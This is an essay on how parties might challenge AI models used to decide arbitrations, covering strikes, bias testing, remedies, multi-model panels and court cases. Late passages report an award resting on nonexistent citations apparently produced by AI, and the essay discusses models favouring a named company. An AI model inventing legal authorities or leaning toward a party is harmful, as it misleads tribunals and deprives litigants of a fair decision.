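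If a company ran its own tests, its 15 days to object should run from the day it got the results or the day it learned which model would decide, whichever is later. The two sides will then have different deadlines, but each will have 15 days from actual knowledge.

If each new critical study restarts the time limit for objecting, a party that dislikes the AI's summary of its case could wait for the next study and use it to challenge the AI. The time limit should therefore restart only if the study concerns the same version of the AI and contains information that the provider's notice did not. In a dispute between two large companies, the ordinary time limits can stay as they are, since both can afford to ask questions at the start.

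### Challenges without a reason

All these problems come from having to know and prove something. A peremptory challenge avoids them because it requires no evidence. The California Code of Civil Procedure's *Section 170.6* (2024) lets a party to a court case replace the judge by swearing to a belief that the judge is prejudiced. In a civil case assigned to one judge throughout, the party generally has 15 days from notice of the assignment to make the challenge. Each side gets one challenge, which co-defendants or co-plaintiffs must share, and the court picks the replacement. A party that wins a reversal on appeal may get another challenge if the same judge would hear the new trial.

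In federal court, a party who objects to a judge must swear to the facts and reasons for believing the judge is biased, and judges have applied this requirement strictly. In *Liteky v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a judge's impatience or even anger in court does not normally prove bias.

*Perfecting the Judicial Peremptory Challenge*, a law review note, examined California's orders on peremptory challenge motions in 2021. It found that parties seldom used the right, but some abused it. The note proposes letting the challenged judge respond with evidence and having an independent judge decide. The main risks it identifies are that lawyers will shop for a friendly judge, discriminate against judges by race or sex, or damage an innocent person's reputation.

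Only the worry about shopping for a favorable decision-maker applies fully to models, since a model has no career to damage. A strike without cause also suits a customer who distrusts a model but can't afford to test it. Challenges for cause are still necessary, because they produce reasons that other people can use, and because a party shouldn't have to use its only strike on a model that its opponent owns.

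### Steering a case with strikes

Suppose an institution has run five models on the same closed consumer cases, and consumers win 30% of them under model A, 26% under B, 22% under C, 18% under D and 14% under E. If the institution draws a model at random for each case, consumers win 22% on average.

If both sides have unlimited strikes but only the company knows the figures, the company will get E every time, without asking for it or giving a reason. For example, if the institution draws B, then A, D and C, the company strikes each one until only E is left. The order of the draw makes no difference. Over 1,000 claims, consumers win 140 instead of 220.

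If the customer also knows the figures and can strike models as freely as the company, no model is left, because the company strikes all but E and the customer strikes all but A.

If each side can strike one name from the full list, the company strikes A and an informed customer strikes E. The institution then draws from B, C and D, and consumers again win 22% on average. If the customer strikes at random or not at all, the average is 20%.

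| Strikes per side | Consumer wins if both sides know the figures | Consumer wins if only the company knows them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 22% |
| One | 22% | 20% |
| Two | 22% | 18% |
| Unlimited | No model left | 14% |

One strike therefore limits the company's gain from its private knowledge to two points, compared with eight under unlimited strikes. Using a list of five also matters, because a single strike would remove a third of the options on a list of three.

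Watt and Burns explain that in California a party can disqualify any number of proposed arbitrators, as long as each objection rests on a required disclosure. The limit of one strike without cause applies only to arbitrators appointed by a court. If the rule covered models, a company could strike any model that had decided one of its earlier cases, because the earlier case would require a disclosure.

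### When only one side knows whom to strike

The column for uninformed customers is the more realistic one. Egan and colleagues studied about 5,000 disputes between investors and brokerage firms from 1998 to 2019. Both sides receive a random list of arbitrators and strike the ones they don't want. Arbitrators friendly to the industry were 50% more likely to be chosen than those friendly to consumers. If both sides were equally well informed, they would strike the arbitrators at both extremes, and an arbitrator's leaning would not affect the chance of selection. Some firms reportedly keep private "strike lists". The firms' advantage grew with experience and shrank when the investor had a lawyer who specialized in arbitration.

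An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the sum claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000.

Egan and colleagues then simulated other ways of choosing arbitrators. They estimate that appointing arbitrators without input from the parties would raise the average award to consumers by about $60,000, and that giving each side more strikes, which reformers had proposed to help consumers, would lower awards substantially. The same mechanism applies to disputes over phone bills, though the dollar amounts would differ because the simulation covered one industry with large claims.

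Arbitrators earn money only when the parties select them, so they all come to favour the side that knows how to strike. This accounts for about 40% of the estimated $60,000, and customers cannot fix it by striking arbitrators. Likewise, if companies keep striking an AI model, its provider would earn less and have a reason to make the model's instructions friendlier to companies. An institution can remove that reason by giving every model on the list a fixed share of the cases.

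A company with 10,000 cases can also use its single strike against model A in each one, so that A never hears a case from any of the company's customers. For small consumer claims, a random draw with no strikes for the company is probably fairest, though the customer could still have one. The company might object that the Model Law requires equal treatment of the parties, but the company has already chosen the provider and written the clause. In the example, a well-advised customer who strikes E raises the consumers' average to 24%, a modest advantage. A consumer organization could publish the name of the model to strike, so that customers needn't research it themselves.

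Businesses of similar size can have one strike each, with both able to see the test results. If the provider changes the version during the case, each side should get a new strike, because it used its first strike on a different list.

A strike can also send the case to a person instead of another model. The AAA's AI service already comes close to this, because either side can refuse the AI without giving a reason. A party can't use a refusal to steer the case to the model it likes best. But the right to refuse is of little use to someone with a $60 claim if a human arbitrator costs them more or takes months longer, so the company should pay the difference in cost.

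## Ruling on a challenge and replacing the model

A strike without a reason takes effect as soon as a party uses it, but when a party challenges for cause, someone must weigh the evidence and decide what happens to the case.

Suppose Dana Reyes, in the invented refrigerator dispute, files a one-page objection ten days after Harbour's notice. A consumer group has run 120 closed files through Tern 3.2 twice, once with Northway's name and once with an invented retailer's. The winner changed in nine files. In eight, the seller won only under Northway's name, and in the ninth, only under the invented name. Harmless edits changed two results, one in each direction.

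A split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 would arise by chance about 4% of the time, according to the exact test. Reyes therefore has decent evidence that the model reacts to a party's identity. But she didn't run the experiment herself and can't afford to repeat it, and Harbour replies that the group picked unusual files.

### Who should rule?

The human reviewer, Priya Shah, could rule fastest because she already has the file. The Model Law's default procedure also sends a challenge to the tribunal first. But Harbour pays Shah, she may have read a draft she agrees with, and the dispute is about statistics.

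Arbitral institutions often rule on challenges to human arbitrators themselves. AAA's *Administrative Review Council* reports 1,572 challenges between January 2013 and September 2024, or about 130 a year. The council often rules within a week, and in an emergency within a day. The AAA describes the council's members as its current and former senior executives. Gowling WLG's *LCIA publishes digest of challenges to arbitrators* reports that at the London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA), one or three members of its court read submissions from the parties and the arbitrator, sometimes hold a hearing, and give written reasons.

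An institution has more to lose from a challenge to its AI model than from a challenge to a human arbitrator. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) can replace a human arbitrator with another from its roster, but removing the only model behind its AI service would stop the service and give everyone who had lost under that model a reason to complain. The AAA also does its own bias evaluations of the AI Arbitrator, so a ruling against the model would imply that those checks had missed something.

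The LCIA's published rulings weakly suggest that this matters. LCIA's *Challenge Decision Database* lists the outcomes of 56 challenges decided between October 2010 and March 2022, of which eight succeeded and one partly succeeded. Challenges succeeded in 6 of 14 rulings on a single co-arbitrator, usually a party's nominee, but in only 1 of 24 rulings on a sole arbitrator, whom the institution often selects. Institutions may find it easier to remove other people's choices than their own, or the difference may arise because parties' nominees have more ties to the parties. Either way, a model that the institution selected is in the same position as a sole arbitrator.

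A court is independent and can order a provider to produce documents, but it is far too slow and expensive for a dispute over a $640 refrigerator. It works better as a last resort, as in the Model Law.

For disputes over test results, an outside committee is the best choice. The ICDR, the AAA's international division, already accepts challenges from arbitrations it doesn't run, if both sides agree. Institutions could offer the same service for challenges to each other's models, with a statistician joining the arbitration lawyers on the committee. Providers should pay a fixed levy per case, so that the committee's income doesn't depend on how it rules. Institutions might still treat each other's models leniently in the hope of similar treatment, which is a good reason to publish the committee's decisions.

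The institution can itself decide simple questions that can be answered from a document, such as whether the developer owns shares in a party. Reyes's objection should go to the committee.

Her case also has to stop while the committee works. The American Arbitration Association's AI Led Arbitration Rules allow a pause of up to 30 days if both parties agree, but a party that expects to win has no reason to. The final review is limited to five business days, so the award could easily arrive before the committee rules on the challenge. The rules should pause the case automatically once a challenge has passed an initial screening, with a fixed limit on the pause to discourage stalling.

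### What the objector must show

If the committee demanded full proof at the start, almost no consumer could bring a challenge. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes this problem as a "Catch-22" in which a party needs information about the system to justify its request for access, but needs access to get that information.

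Their clearest example is TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. Defendants wanted to inspect its source code, and courts refused in 21 of the 24 proceedings where the parties disputed access. A California court thought published descriptions and validation studies were enough. A New Jersey court found that the developer was an author of six of the seven studies and ordered access.

The New Jersey defendant had an unusual advantage in arguing for access because experts had already inspected the code of a similar program, FST. They found a step that its published method did not reveal and that could overstate the likelihood of guilt. They could inspect the code only because a judge in another case had ordered disclosure. Without an earlier disclosure like this, a defendant has no such findings to show why access matters.

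*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collected 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions. Among those with an outcome, challengers won 101 of the 109 cases in which they had obtained some evidence about the system and 1 of the 11 in which they had not. Stewart warns that these figures almost certainly reflect selection, since challengers with strong cases are more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. The group without evidence is also very small. The figures suggest that a challenge without such evidence has little hope, but they don't show that obtaining it would make a weak case succeed.

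A two-step procedure would avoid the Catch-22. First, the objector gives a concrete reason to investigate, such as a commercial tie, a jump in the company's win rate after an update, or a published test of the same version. The consumer group's 120 files are more than enough for this step. Second, the provider gives a neutral tester access to the exact version and configuration of the model.

Reyes doesn't need to see Harbour's instructions for this. Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another, so a provider that wants to protect its code can offer supervised testing instead. Stewart proposes letting people rerun a decision about themselves with changed inputs, without seeing inside the system. That works well for a loan application, but in a pending arbitration only the tester should see the results, or the parties would get a preview of the award. The tester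 should also use many closed files, since the result of a single rerun could change by chance.

Suppose the tester runs 300 warranty files under both names and the winner changes in 18, with 15 of the changes favouring Northway. A split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Harbour should then have to offer an innocent explanation or lose the challenge. Reyes shouldn't have to prove that her own result would change, just as a party alleging apparent bias in a human arbitrator doesn't have to prove substantial injustice.

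The test is possible only if the version still exists. Cen and colleagues note that a developer may update or retire a model before anyone can examine it. The provider should therefore secure a right to keep each version available until the time for challenges has passed. If the provider can't produce the version or refuses access, the committee should assume that the test would have supported the challenge.

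The tester should also keep separate copies of the work. In the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, OpenAI gave the publishers two virtual machines on which to search its training data. The newspaper had spent more than 150 hours on the search when the programs and results on one machine disappeared. The two sides blamed each other.

### Who pays for the test?

Running 300 files under two names, five times each, takes 3,000 runs. If each run costs 50 cents, the total is $1,500, more than twice Reyes's claim, not counting the tester's fee. Spread over the 212 awards that Tern 3.2 has drafted for Harbour, that is about $7 per award.

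In consumer cases, the provider should pay for the testing, and the consumer should have to contribute only for a repeat challenge that adds no new evidence. In a dispute between two large companies, the objector can advance the cost and recover it if the challenge succeeds. The tester should reuse the results whenever someone raises the same objection to the same version of the model.

### Comparing the remedies

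The right replacement depends on what was wrong with the model.

| Remedy | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Another version | The lean arrived with an update | The developer may have retired the old version, and its commercial ties remain |
| Another provider | The provider or developer has a conflict | The new provider may use the same model |
| A changed configuration | An instruction caused the lean, or the parties' names sway the model | The tester has to repeat the test |
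| A fresh human decision | A biased draft already exists, or no tested model is available | It costs more, takes longer and brings the human's own views |
| A model panel | The lean is peculiar to one model | It does nothing about a lean that the models share |

Going back to an older version can be arbitrary. If the Lemon cases were returned from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 4.7, ten consumers who lost would win and one who won would lose, but nobody has established which version was right. A party should get the old version only if the new one has failed a test, not merely because the old one produced better results for people in that party's position.

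Changing the model's configuration is usually the easiest remedy. Harbour could replace every party's name with "buyer" or "seller" before Tern reads the file, but the model could still recognize Northway from its warranty terms or order numbers. Retesting is essential because, in Rizner's contract study, adding the same sentence pushed two models in opposite directions. The AAA's rule R-3 lets the association or the human arbitrator "review or direct the AI as needed". This seems broad enough to cover a corrected instruction, but the rule gives the parties no right to ask for one.

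A fresh human decision requires independent judgment, not just a signature on the AI's draft. In *The Silicon Arbiter*, Evans (2026) suggests some signs of such judgment: the arbitrator has the underlying evidence and the expertise and time to assess it, can reject the AI's proposal, and takes personal responsibility for the award. Pressure from the institution to follow the AI counts against independence. Evans proposed these signs to distinguish assisting an arbitrator from replacing one in ordinary cases, but they also suit this remedy. The new arbitrator should work from the parties' documents without seeing the challenged draft, because a wrong draft can mislead even a careful reader.

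Replacing a challenged model with a person is valuable because it removes the particular doubt about the model and gives the parties someone who has to answer for the result. The person won't necessarily apply the law more accurately, as Posner and Saran showed with the war crimes appeal.

Choosing a replacement model needs a different rule from the one for human arbitrators. Under the Model Law, the party that appointed the departing arbitrator appoints the next one. Under this rule, an exchange that tested ten models and picked the strictest would replace it with the second strictest. A party whose choice caused the removal should lose the right to choose again, and the institution should draw a replacement at random. The provider should also finish the case at no extra charge.

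### One finding, many cases

If the UK Supreme Court had removed Mr Rokison from the Halliburton arbitration, one tribunal would have lost its chairman, but a finding against a model version can affect thousands of disputes. The number affected depends on the reason for the finding.

| Finding | Other cases it affects |
|---|---|
| The model favours Northway by name | Northway's cases under that version |
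| The developer owns part of one party | That party's cases on any of the developer's models |
| One company wrote the instructions | That company's cases under those instructions |
| The version puts the burden of proof on the wrong side | Every case under that version and configuration that depended on missing evidence |

The provider should notify the parties in affected pending cases within a few days and stop using the model in those cases unless both sides agree to continue. For Harbour, the affected cases are those involving Northway's customers. A landlord and tenant whose case Tern is also deciding have no reason to stop using it.

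A ruling should bind the provider, which had its chance to defend the model, until it changes something and passes a new test, but it shouldn't bind other parties in the same way. If Reyes had lost because her evidence was weak, the next customer should still be able to bring better evidence. A company in another case should be able to argue that the defect is irrelevant to its dispute, for example because both sides agree on the facts.

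### Publishing the rulings

These procedures work only if later customers hear about the ruling. The LCIA has for years published its decisions on challenges to human arbitrators, which show parties what kind of objection succeeds. The LCIA says that challenges are rare and successful ones are rarer still. Clifford Chance's *LCIA publishes third set of arbitrator challenge decisions* (2024) counts 84 decisions in the LCIA's database, the latest in full text with limited redactions.

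The LCIA hides names, which makes sense for human arbitrators, who have careers to protect, and for parties who chose a private procedure. A published ruling on a model should give the model's name and version, which are the most useful part, along with the ground for the challenge, the test results and the remedy. It should leave out only the parties' details, where possible. In the Reyes case, Northway's name would have to stay in, because its other customers couldn't otherwise tell that the ruling concerns them.

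The collection should also include challenges that never reach a ruling. Clifford Chance points out that the LCIA's figures exclude objections to disclosures made before an appointment. A provider could easily exploit a similar gap by quietly switching models for every customer who objects and keeping the old one for everybody else. The provider should therefore report each withdrawal of a model, even if it admits no fault.

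### Approved model lists

An approved list allows part of the vetting to happen before any dispute. A neutral body could admit a model version only after the version has passed a test on closed files and its developer has disclosed its investors and promised to keep the version available. Wolters Kluwer recommends such lists but leaves open who should maintain them and what happens when a new version tends to decide differently. The simplest solution to the second problem is to require separate approval for each new version.

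Companies may argue that an approved model cannot be challenged, but a general test on 300 files could easily miss a bias towards one retailer. Approval should therefore count only as evidence of ordinary competence.

The other drawback is uniformity. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. A body that admits only the top scorers may end up with a list of models that give nearly the same opinions. It should set a minimum standard and then choose a varied set of models from those that meet it.

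### Should earlier awards be reopened?

Awards are supposed to end disputes. The winner may have spent the money, and the AAA's rules allow only minor corrections afterwards. But a customer who lost in September because the model favoured Northway has the same complaint as Reyes, and Stewart lists a successful challenge that corrects nothing as one of five ways the right to contest a decision fails.

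A finding about a version shows that some awards are probably wrong, but not which ones. Suppose that 17 of Harbour's 212 awards under Tern 3.2 involved Northway and that Northway won 12 of them. In the neutral test, Northway's name gained it a net 12 cases in 300, or 4%, so it probably owes about one of its 17 results to the bias. A human arbitrator could reread the files for Northway's 12 wins in a few days, which is worth the time to find the customer who probably lost because of the bias.

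Rerunning the files first would save a lot of human work when the caseload is large. If the Lemon results held across 10,000 claims, Opus 4.8 would rule for the company in about 9,500 of them. Running those files through Opus 4.7 would identify roughly 1,000 where the result changes, and people could review only those. This method misses any error that both versions make.

The provider can't reopen an award on its own authority, so it needs to specify in its rules, in advance, when it will. A sensible rule would offer the loser a free human review if the committee has found bias tied to a party's identity or an undisclosed conflict, and if the award is less than, say, a year old. If the committee has found only that the model reads the burden of proof strictly, but within the normal range of legal views, earlier awards should stand. Companies should have the same right to review when a model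 favours consumers, although for very small sums the provider might do better to compensate the company than to try to recover $60 from a customer.

The provider must also write to the people affected, because a consumer whose case ended months ago won't be reading release notes.

The best time to adopt such a rule is before AI tools have issued many awards. The AAA's tool had issued none as of March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

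### Could a large panel make challenges unnecessary?

Models are cheap enough for dozens to vote on one case, as hundreds of citizens did in the courts of ancient Athens. In Wolters Kluwer, Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean of Kleros ask whether challenges would still be needed with such a large panel, or whether we could rely on the law of large numbers to cancel out each member's bias.

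The mathematics is old and simple. Suppose that a consumer deserves to win and that each of *n* models, an odd number, wrongly finds for the company with probability *p*. If the models err independently, the probability that the majority is wrong is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

Here *k* is the number of models that err, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which ones. For five models, the majority errs if three, four or five of them do:

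P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If each model errs against the consumer 30% of the time, the three terms are 0.132, 0.028 and 0.002, so the majority errs about 16% of the time. But if each errs 60% of the time, the majority errs about 68% of the time, because voting strengthens whichever answer the models give more often. With 25 models instead of five, the majority's error rates become about 2% and 85%.

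If all the models err on the same cases, voting doesn't reduce errors. Real models fall between this extreme and fully independent errors. The middle column below assumes that all five act like a single model in 39% of cases and err independently in the rest, which gives every pair an error correlation of 0.39.

| How often each model errs | Majority error, independent | Majority error, correlation 0.39 | Majority error, identical mistakes |
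|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 22% | 30% |
| 60% | 68% | 65% | 60% |

In the first row of that example, adding more models could never bring the error below about 12%, because the panel behaves like a single model in 39% of cases.

A panel can also do slightly worse than one model even when the models' average error rate looks safe. Suppose that models never err when the company's records are complete and err 60% of the time when records are missing, and that half the cases are of each kind. One model then errs in 30% of cases on average. A five-model majority errs in 68% of the cases with missing records and none of the others, or 34% overall.

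The Lemon cases allow a rough check of the proposal on Kleros's own data, using a panel of ChatGPT and the two versions of Claude. The two versions of Claude agreed on a consumer win in only four cases. ChatGPT found for the consumer in three cases, so its vote could have added at most three more. The panel would have found for between four and seven of the 99 consumers, while the human jurors found for at least nine. This is a weak panel by the standards that Kleros's team proposes, because two of its three members come from one family, but it shows that a majority can outvote the member that came closest to the jurors.

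### How often models share errors

The figure of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families on deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This task resembles a small part of an arbitrator's work. The benchmark was the majority view of 100 people on each item.

Kohli converts the correlation into a number of effective votes, meaning how many independent voters would carry the same information. For *n* models with an average error correlation *r*, it is

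effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

With nine models and r = 0.391, the result is 9/4.13, or about 2.2. The first five models account for about 90% of that, and adding more models could never raise it above 2.6. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure, depending on the dataset. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Two other studies compared a majority vote with the best single model. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, whereas random guesses among the three wrong options would match only a third of the time. *SLMJury* (2026) tested every possible panel of three from the five best small models in a grading task. It also let models debate, which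 made them less accurate than the best debater alone.

| Study | Panel | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, first dataset | 9 models | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Kohli, second dataset | 9 models | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Kohli, third dataset | 9 models | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Manrique and colleagues | 15 models | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| *SLMJury*, best panel | 3 models | 89.55% | 89.61% |

The comparison is a little unfair to panels, because the researchers used the correct answers to identify the best model, and an arbitration institution may not know which model is best for its cases. On Kohli's first dataset, the nine models averaged 67.5%, so the panel beat the average member by 4.5 points. If the models had made their errors independently, at the same rates, the panel would have reached about 94%.

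Choosing models from different developers helps less than one would expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models on true and false claims and measured how often two of them accepted the same false one. For error rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation *r*, that rate is

p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgments from their internal activity and found a correlation of 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. If two models each accept 25% of false claims, that difference lowers their shared errors only from 13% to 11%. Measured shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the judgments and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Using more accurate models reduced shared errors more reliably than using more varied ones.

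Correlations between pairs of models can also make a large panel look safer than it is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as the pairwise correlations predicted, and voting cannot find an answer that no model gives. Some of those 17 apparent failures could be mistakes in the answer key. The paper also found that a mixed group of models beats repeated runs of one model when their quality is similar.

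None of these experiments used complete disputes between two parties. The Colombian questions come closest, and on those the panel scored six points lower than the best model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the majority often outvoted the models that were right.

### Which challenges a panel could replace

A panel of models can make some challenges unnecessary. If one member is unusually strict with claimants and the rest are not, the others will usually outvote it. Updating one member will also change fewer results than updating a sole decider. A company gains less by studying a single model if the institution draws five at random for each case. Five models from different developers are probably enough, given how little the later members of Kohli's panel added.

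A conflict of interest still warrants a challenge even when other models can outvote the conflicted one. Suppose that one of five models belongs to a party and always votes for it, while the other four vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way. Those four will split evenly in 37.5% of cases (6 of 16), leaving the party's model to decide the outcome. The law on human tribunals has never relied on the other members to outvote a conflicted arbitrator. In *Commonwealth Coatings*, a conflict involving one of three arbitrators was enough to overturn the award.

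A panel also can't correct an error that all its members share. If a company instructs every model to count missing records against the customer, adding more models won't help. The same is true of a shared default about the burden of proof, or a bias that all the models learned from similar text. If the company chooses the pool from which the panel is drawn, it can fill the pool with strict models, and even an honest random draw will then select strict ones.

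The votes are more useful as a warning that a decision may be wrong. A provider could send every split decision to a human arbitrator and have people check a random sample of the unanimous ones, since the models can all make the same mistake. The parties should keep the right to challenge the models' shared instructions, the list from which the provider draws the panel, and any member with a conflict of interest.

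## Contesting the award in court

If a customer learns only after losing which model decided her case, it is too late to challenge the model. She can still ask a court to set aside the award or, if the award orders her to pay, oppose enforcement when the winner tries to collect. Either way, she has to show a fault in the process, because the court won't review whether the decision was correct.

Under section 12 of the Federal Arbitration Act, a party has three months from delivery of the award to notify the other side of a motion to vacate it. Quebec's limit is also three months. That may be too short for the provider's win rates to show that a new version of the AI favors one side.

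Courts occasionally extend the deadline for challenging an award when a party couldn't have discovered the problem sooner. In *Move v. Citigroup* (2016), the chairman of an arbitration panel had falsely claimed to be a lawyer, and the losing side found out years after the award. A US appeals court allowed the late challenge and vacated the award. The case should help a party whom a provider misled about a model, but it is less useful to a party who was never told about the model.

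### Matching the complaint to a ground

Section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act lists four grounds for vacating an award: fraud or corruption in obtaining it, evident partiality in the arbitrators, misconduct such as refusing to hear relevant evidence, and arbitrators who "exceeded their powers".

Under the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty, courts in more than 170 countries enforce arbitration awards made abroad. Article V lets a court refuse if, for example, the losing party had no proper notice of the arbitrator's appointment or couldn't present its case, the tribunal or procedure departed from the parties' agreement, or enforcement would violate public policy. Article V protects only a party facing enforcement. If a consumer's claim fails, there is nothing to enforce against her, so she needs a court to set the award aside.

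| Complaint | Section 10 | Article V | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine decided without authority | Exceeded powers | Departure from the agreed tribunal or procedure | Good, if the party can prove it |
| Undisclosed use of AI | Misconduct, or exceeded powers | Unable to present its case, or departure from the agreed procedure | Depends on what the AI did |
| Undisclosed model or version | Exceeded powers, if the rules or contract promised a particular one | Departure from the agreed procedure, or no proper notice of the appointment | Poor without such a promise |
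| Partiality | Evident partiality | Departure from the agreed procedure, or public policy | Better for a conflict of interest than for a statistical lean |

A party's strongest complaint is that it agreed to a human arbitrator and a machine decided the case without authorization. It is less clear whether courts can enforce an award when the parties agreed to a machine, as Arbitrus's customers do. Evans concludes that the Federal Arbitration Act, as it stands, does not allow US courts to enforce an award made without human involvement. The law professor Amy Schmitz told Bloomberg Government that enforceability is questionable if no human signs off, but she also said that the Act basically requires courts to enforce agreements and awards on their own terms. French law is clearer because it allows only a natural person to serve as an arbitrator.

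Lawyers disagree about when an arbitrator's undisclosed use of AI puts an award at risk. Maurer (2026), in *AI = Arbitrators' Intelligence*, warns that an award may fail if the arbitrator used AI for tasks relevant to the decision without every party's explicit consent. Aceris Law's *Can Arbitrators Ask Artificial Intelligence for Its View on Legal Issues?* (2026) distinguishes between asking a model to find authorities on limitation clauses, which is research, and asking it which party has the stronger argument, which comes close to handing over the decision. If the model suggests a legal argument that neither side raised and the arbitrator adopts it without telling the parties, the losing party can also complain that it never had a chance to answer.

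The identity of the model matters legally only if somebody has promised to use a particular one. In the invented Reyes case, Harbour promised not to replace Tern 3.2 without telling her. If Harbour secretly ran Tern 3.3, Reyes could argue that it broke the agreed procedure. Without that promise, she would probably have no ground to contest the award. A provider that discloses the version therefore also gives the parties a legal right.

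Partiality is harder to prove when a person signed the award. Section 10 refers to partiality "in the arbitrators", so the winner will say that the human arbitrator was neutral and the model was only a tool. The loser would have to show that bias in the model's draft affected the award. Proof that the model favours companies across 300 files doesn't show that its bias affected a particular award, though a court that applies the looser reading of evident partiality might not require the loser to show this.

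A 2026 petition asks the US Supreme Court to consider an award by an arbitrator who failed to disclose an earlier censure over campaign contributions, according to Law360's *Justices Asked To Clarify Arbitrator Bias Vacatur Rule*. The case could clarify how much such a failure matters when a party contests an award. The censure, like an AI model's test results, concerns the decision-maker's record rather than a tie to either party.

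### LaPaglia v. Valve

John LaPaglia bought computer games through Steam, Valve's online store. In October 2023 he began an arbitration at the AAA, claiming that Valve's abuse of a monopoly had cost him $3,266.72. The arbitrator, Michael Saydah, combined his case with those of 22 other customers and heard them over ten days. On 7 January 2025, 15 days after the final brief, Saydah rejected all of LaPaglia's claims in a 29-page award.

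LaPaglia (2025), in *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, sought to vacate the award on three grounds: he had not agreed to the combined hearing, Saydah had refused to admit an expert report on Valve's market share, and Saydah had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. The contract called for "a neutral arbitrator" and a written statement of reasons, which LaPaglia took to mean a human's reasons.

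LaPaglia's evidence of AI use was circumstantial. During a break, Saydah had told the lawyers that he had used ChatGPT to write a short article on an aviation club. He had also said he wanted to finish the case before an upcoming trip to the Galapagos. The award contained statements that nobody had made in the hearing, including one that the gaming platform Roblox was succeeding with horror elements. LaPaglia called this a typical AI invention because Roblox is for children. Roblox does host horror games, so the statement was not obviously false, though it came from outside the record. A law clerk also asked ChatGPT whether a human or an AI had written the Roblox paragraph, and the response was that it seemed to be AI-generated.

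Valve replied that this last item was LaPaglia's only real evidence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* reproduces the reply, in which Valve added that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's counsel from the arbitration for citing cases that AI had made up. Valve also pointed out that the petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 Virginia case that doesn't contain it.

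In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro of the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition on 9 December for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on any of these arguments. The Federal Arbitration Act sets rules for vacating awards but does not by itself give federal courts jurisdiction. A party needs a separate basis, usually a question of federal law or a dispute of more than $75,000 between citizens of different states.

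LaPaglia's arbitration involved federal antitrust law, but under the Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *Badgerow v. Walters*, a judge deciding whether the court has jurisdiction may look only at the application to vacate, not at the underlying dispute. The amount at stake did not give the court jurisdiction either, since the award was for zero dollars and even triple damages would have come to only $9,800.16. LaPaglia argued that his lawyers' fees would exceed $75,000 if he won a new hearing, but the judge found that he had not supported this figure and that she could not have counted the fees in any case.

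The ruling therefore leaves open whether Saydah used AI, whether he should have told the parties, and whether an arbitrator who lets AI draft an award exceeds his powers. LaPaglia had not argued that Saydah broke a duty to disclose.

The ruling affects where people can challenge an award. Most consumers with small claims will have to go to a state court, and the winning party may file there first. Valve asked a Washington State court to confirm the award six weeks before LaPaglia filed his petition, and reported that the court confirmed it in June 2025.

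### ARIHQ v. Santé Québec

A residential care provider in Montreal, Centre de Santé Osman, claimed about C$1,225,000 from the public health authority for places it had kept available between 2019 and 2022. The contract gave the provider 90 days to give formal notice of a dispute. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021, and ARIHQ, the association that represents such providers, sent the notice in August 2024. The two sides chose Michel Jeanniot as arbitrator from a list of ten names. After a half-day hearing, he dismissed the claim as too late.

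Osman and ARIHQ asked the Quebec Superior Court to annul the award, and Judge Martin Sheehan gave his decision on 22 April in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026). They argued first that the 90-day limit violated a mandatory rule against shortening limitation periods by contract. Sheehan rejected this because an arbitrator's legal error is not a ground for annulment, even when it concerns a mandatory rule.

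The second argument succeeded. Jeanniot's own analysis relied on one article and four decisions, none of which exists. The reference numbers for the three court decisions led to unrelated cases, and Quebec's legal information service confirmed that the fourth decision, an arbitral award, was fictitious. The health authority objected that only an expert could show that AI was involved. Sheehan answered that the claim had to meet the ordinary civil standard, more likely true than not, and that the false references met it.

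Quebec's code lists failure to follow the agreed procedure as a ground for annulment, but not the use of AI. Sheehan reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to a decision by that person. Writing reasons is part of deciding, because people who try to justify a first impression often discover that it was wrong. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, so that the award reflects only their own opinion. They may still use researchers, clerks and reliable software, provided they remain responsible for the reasoning.

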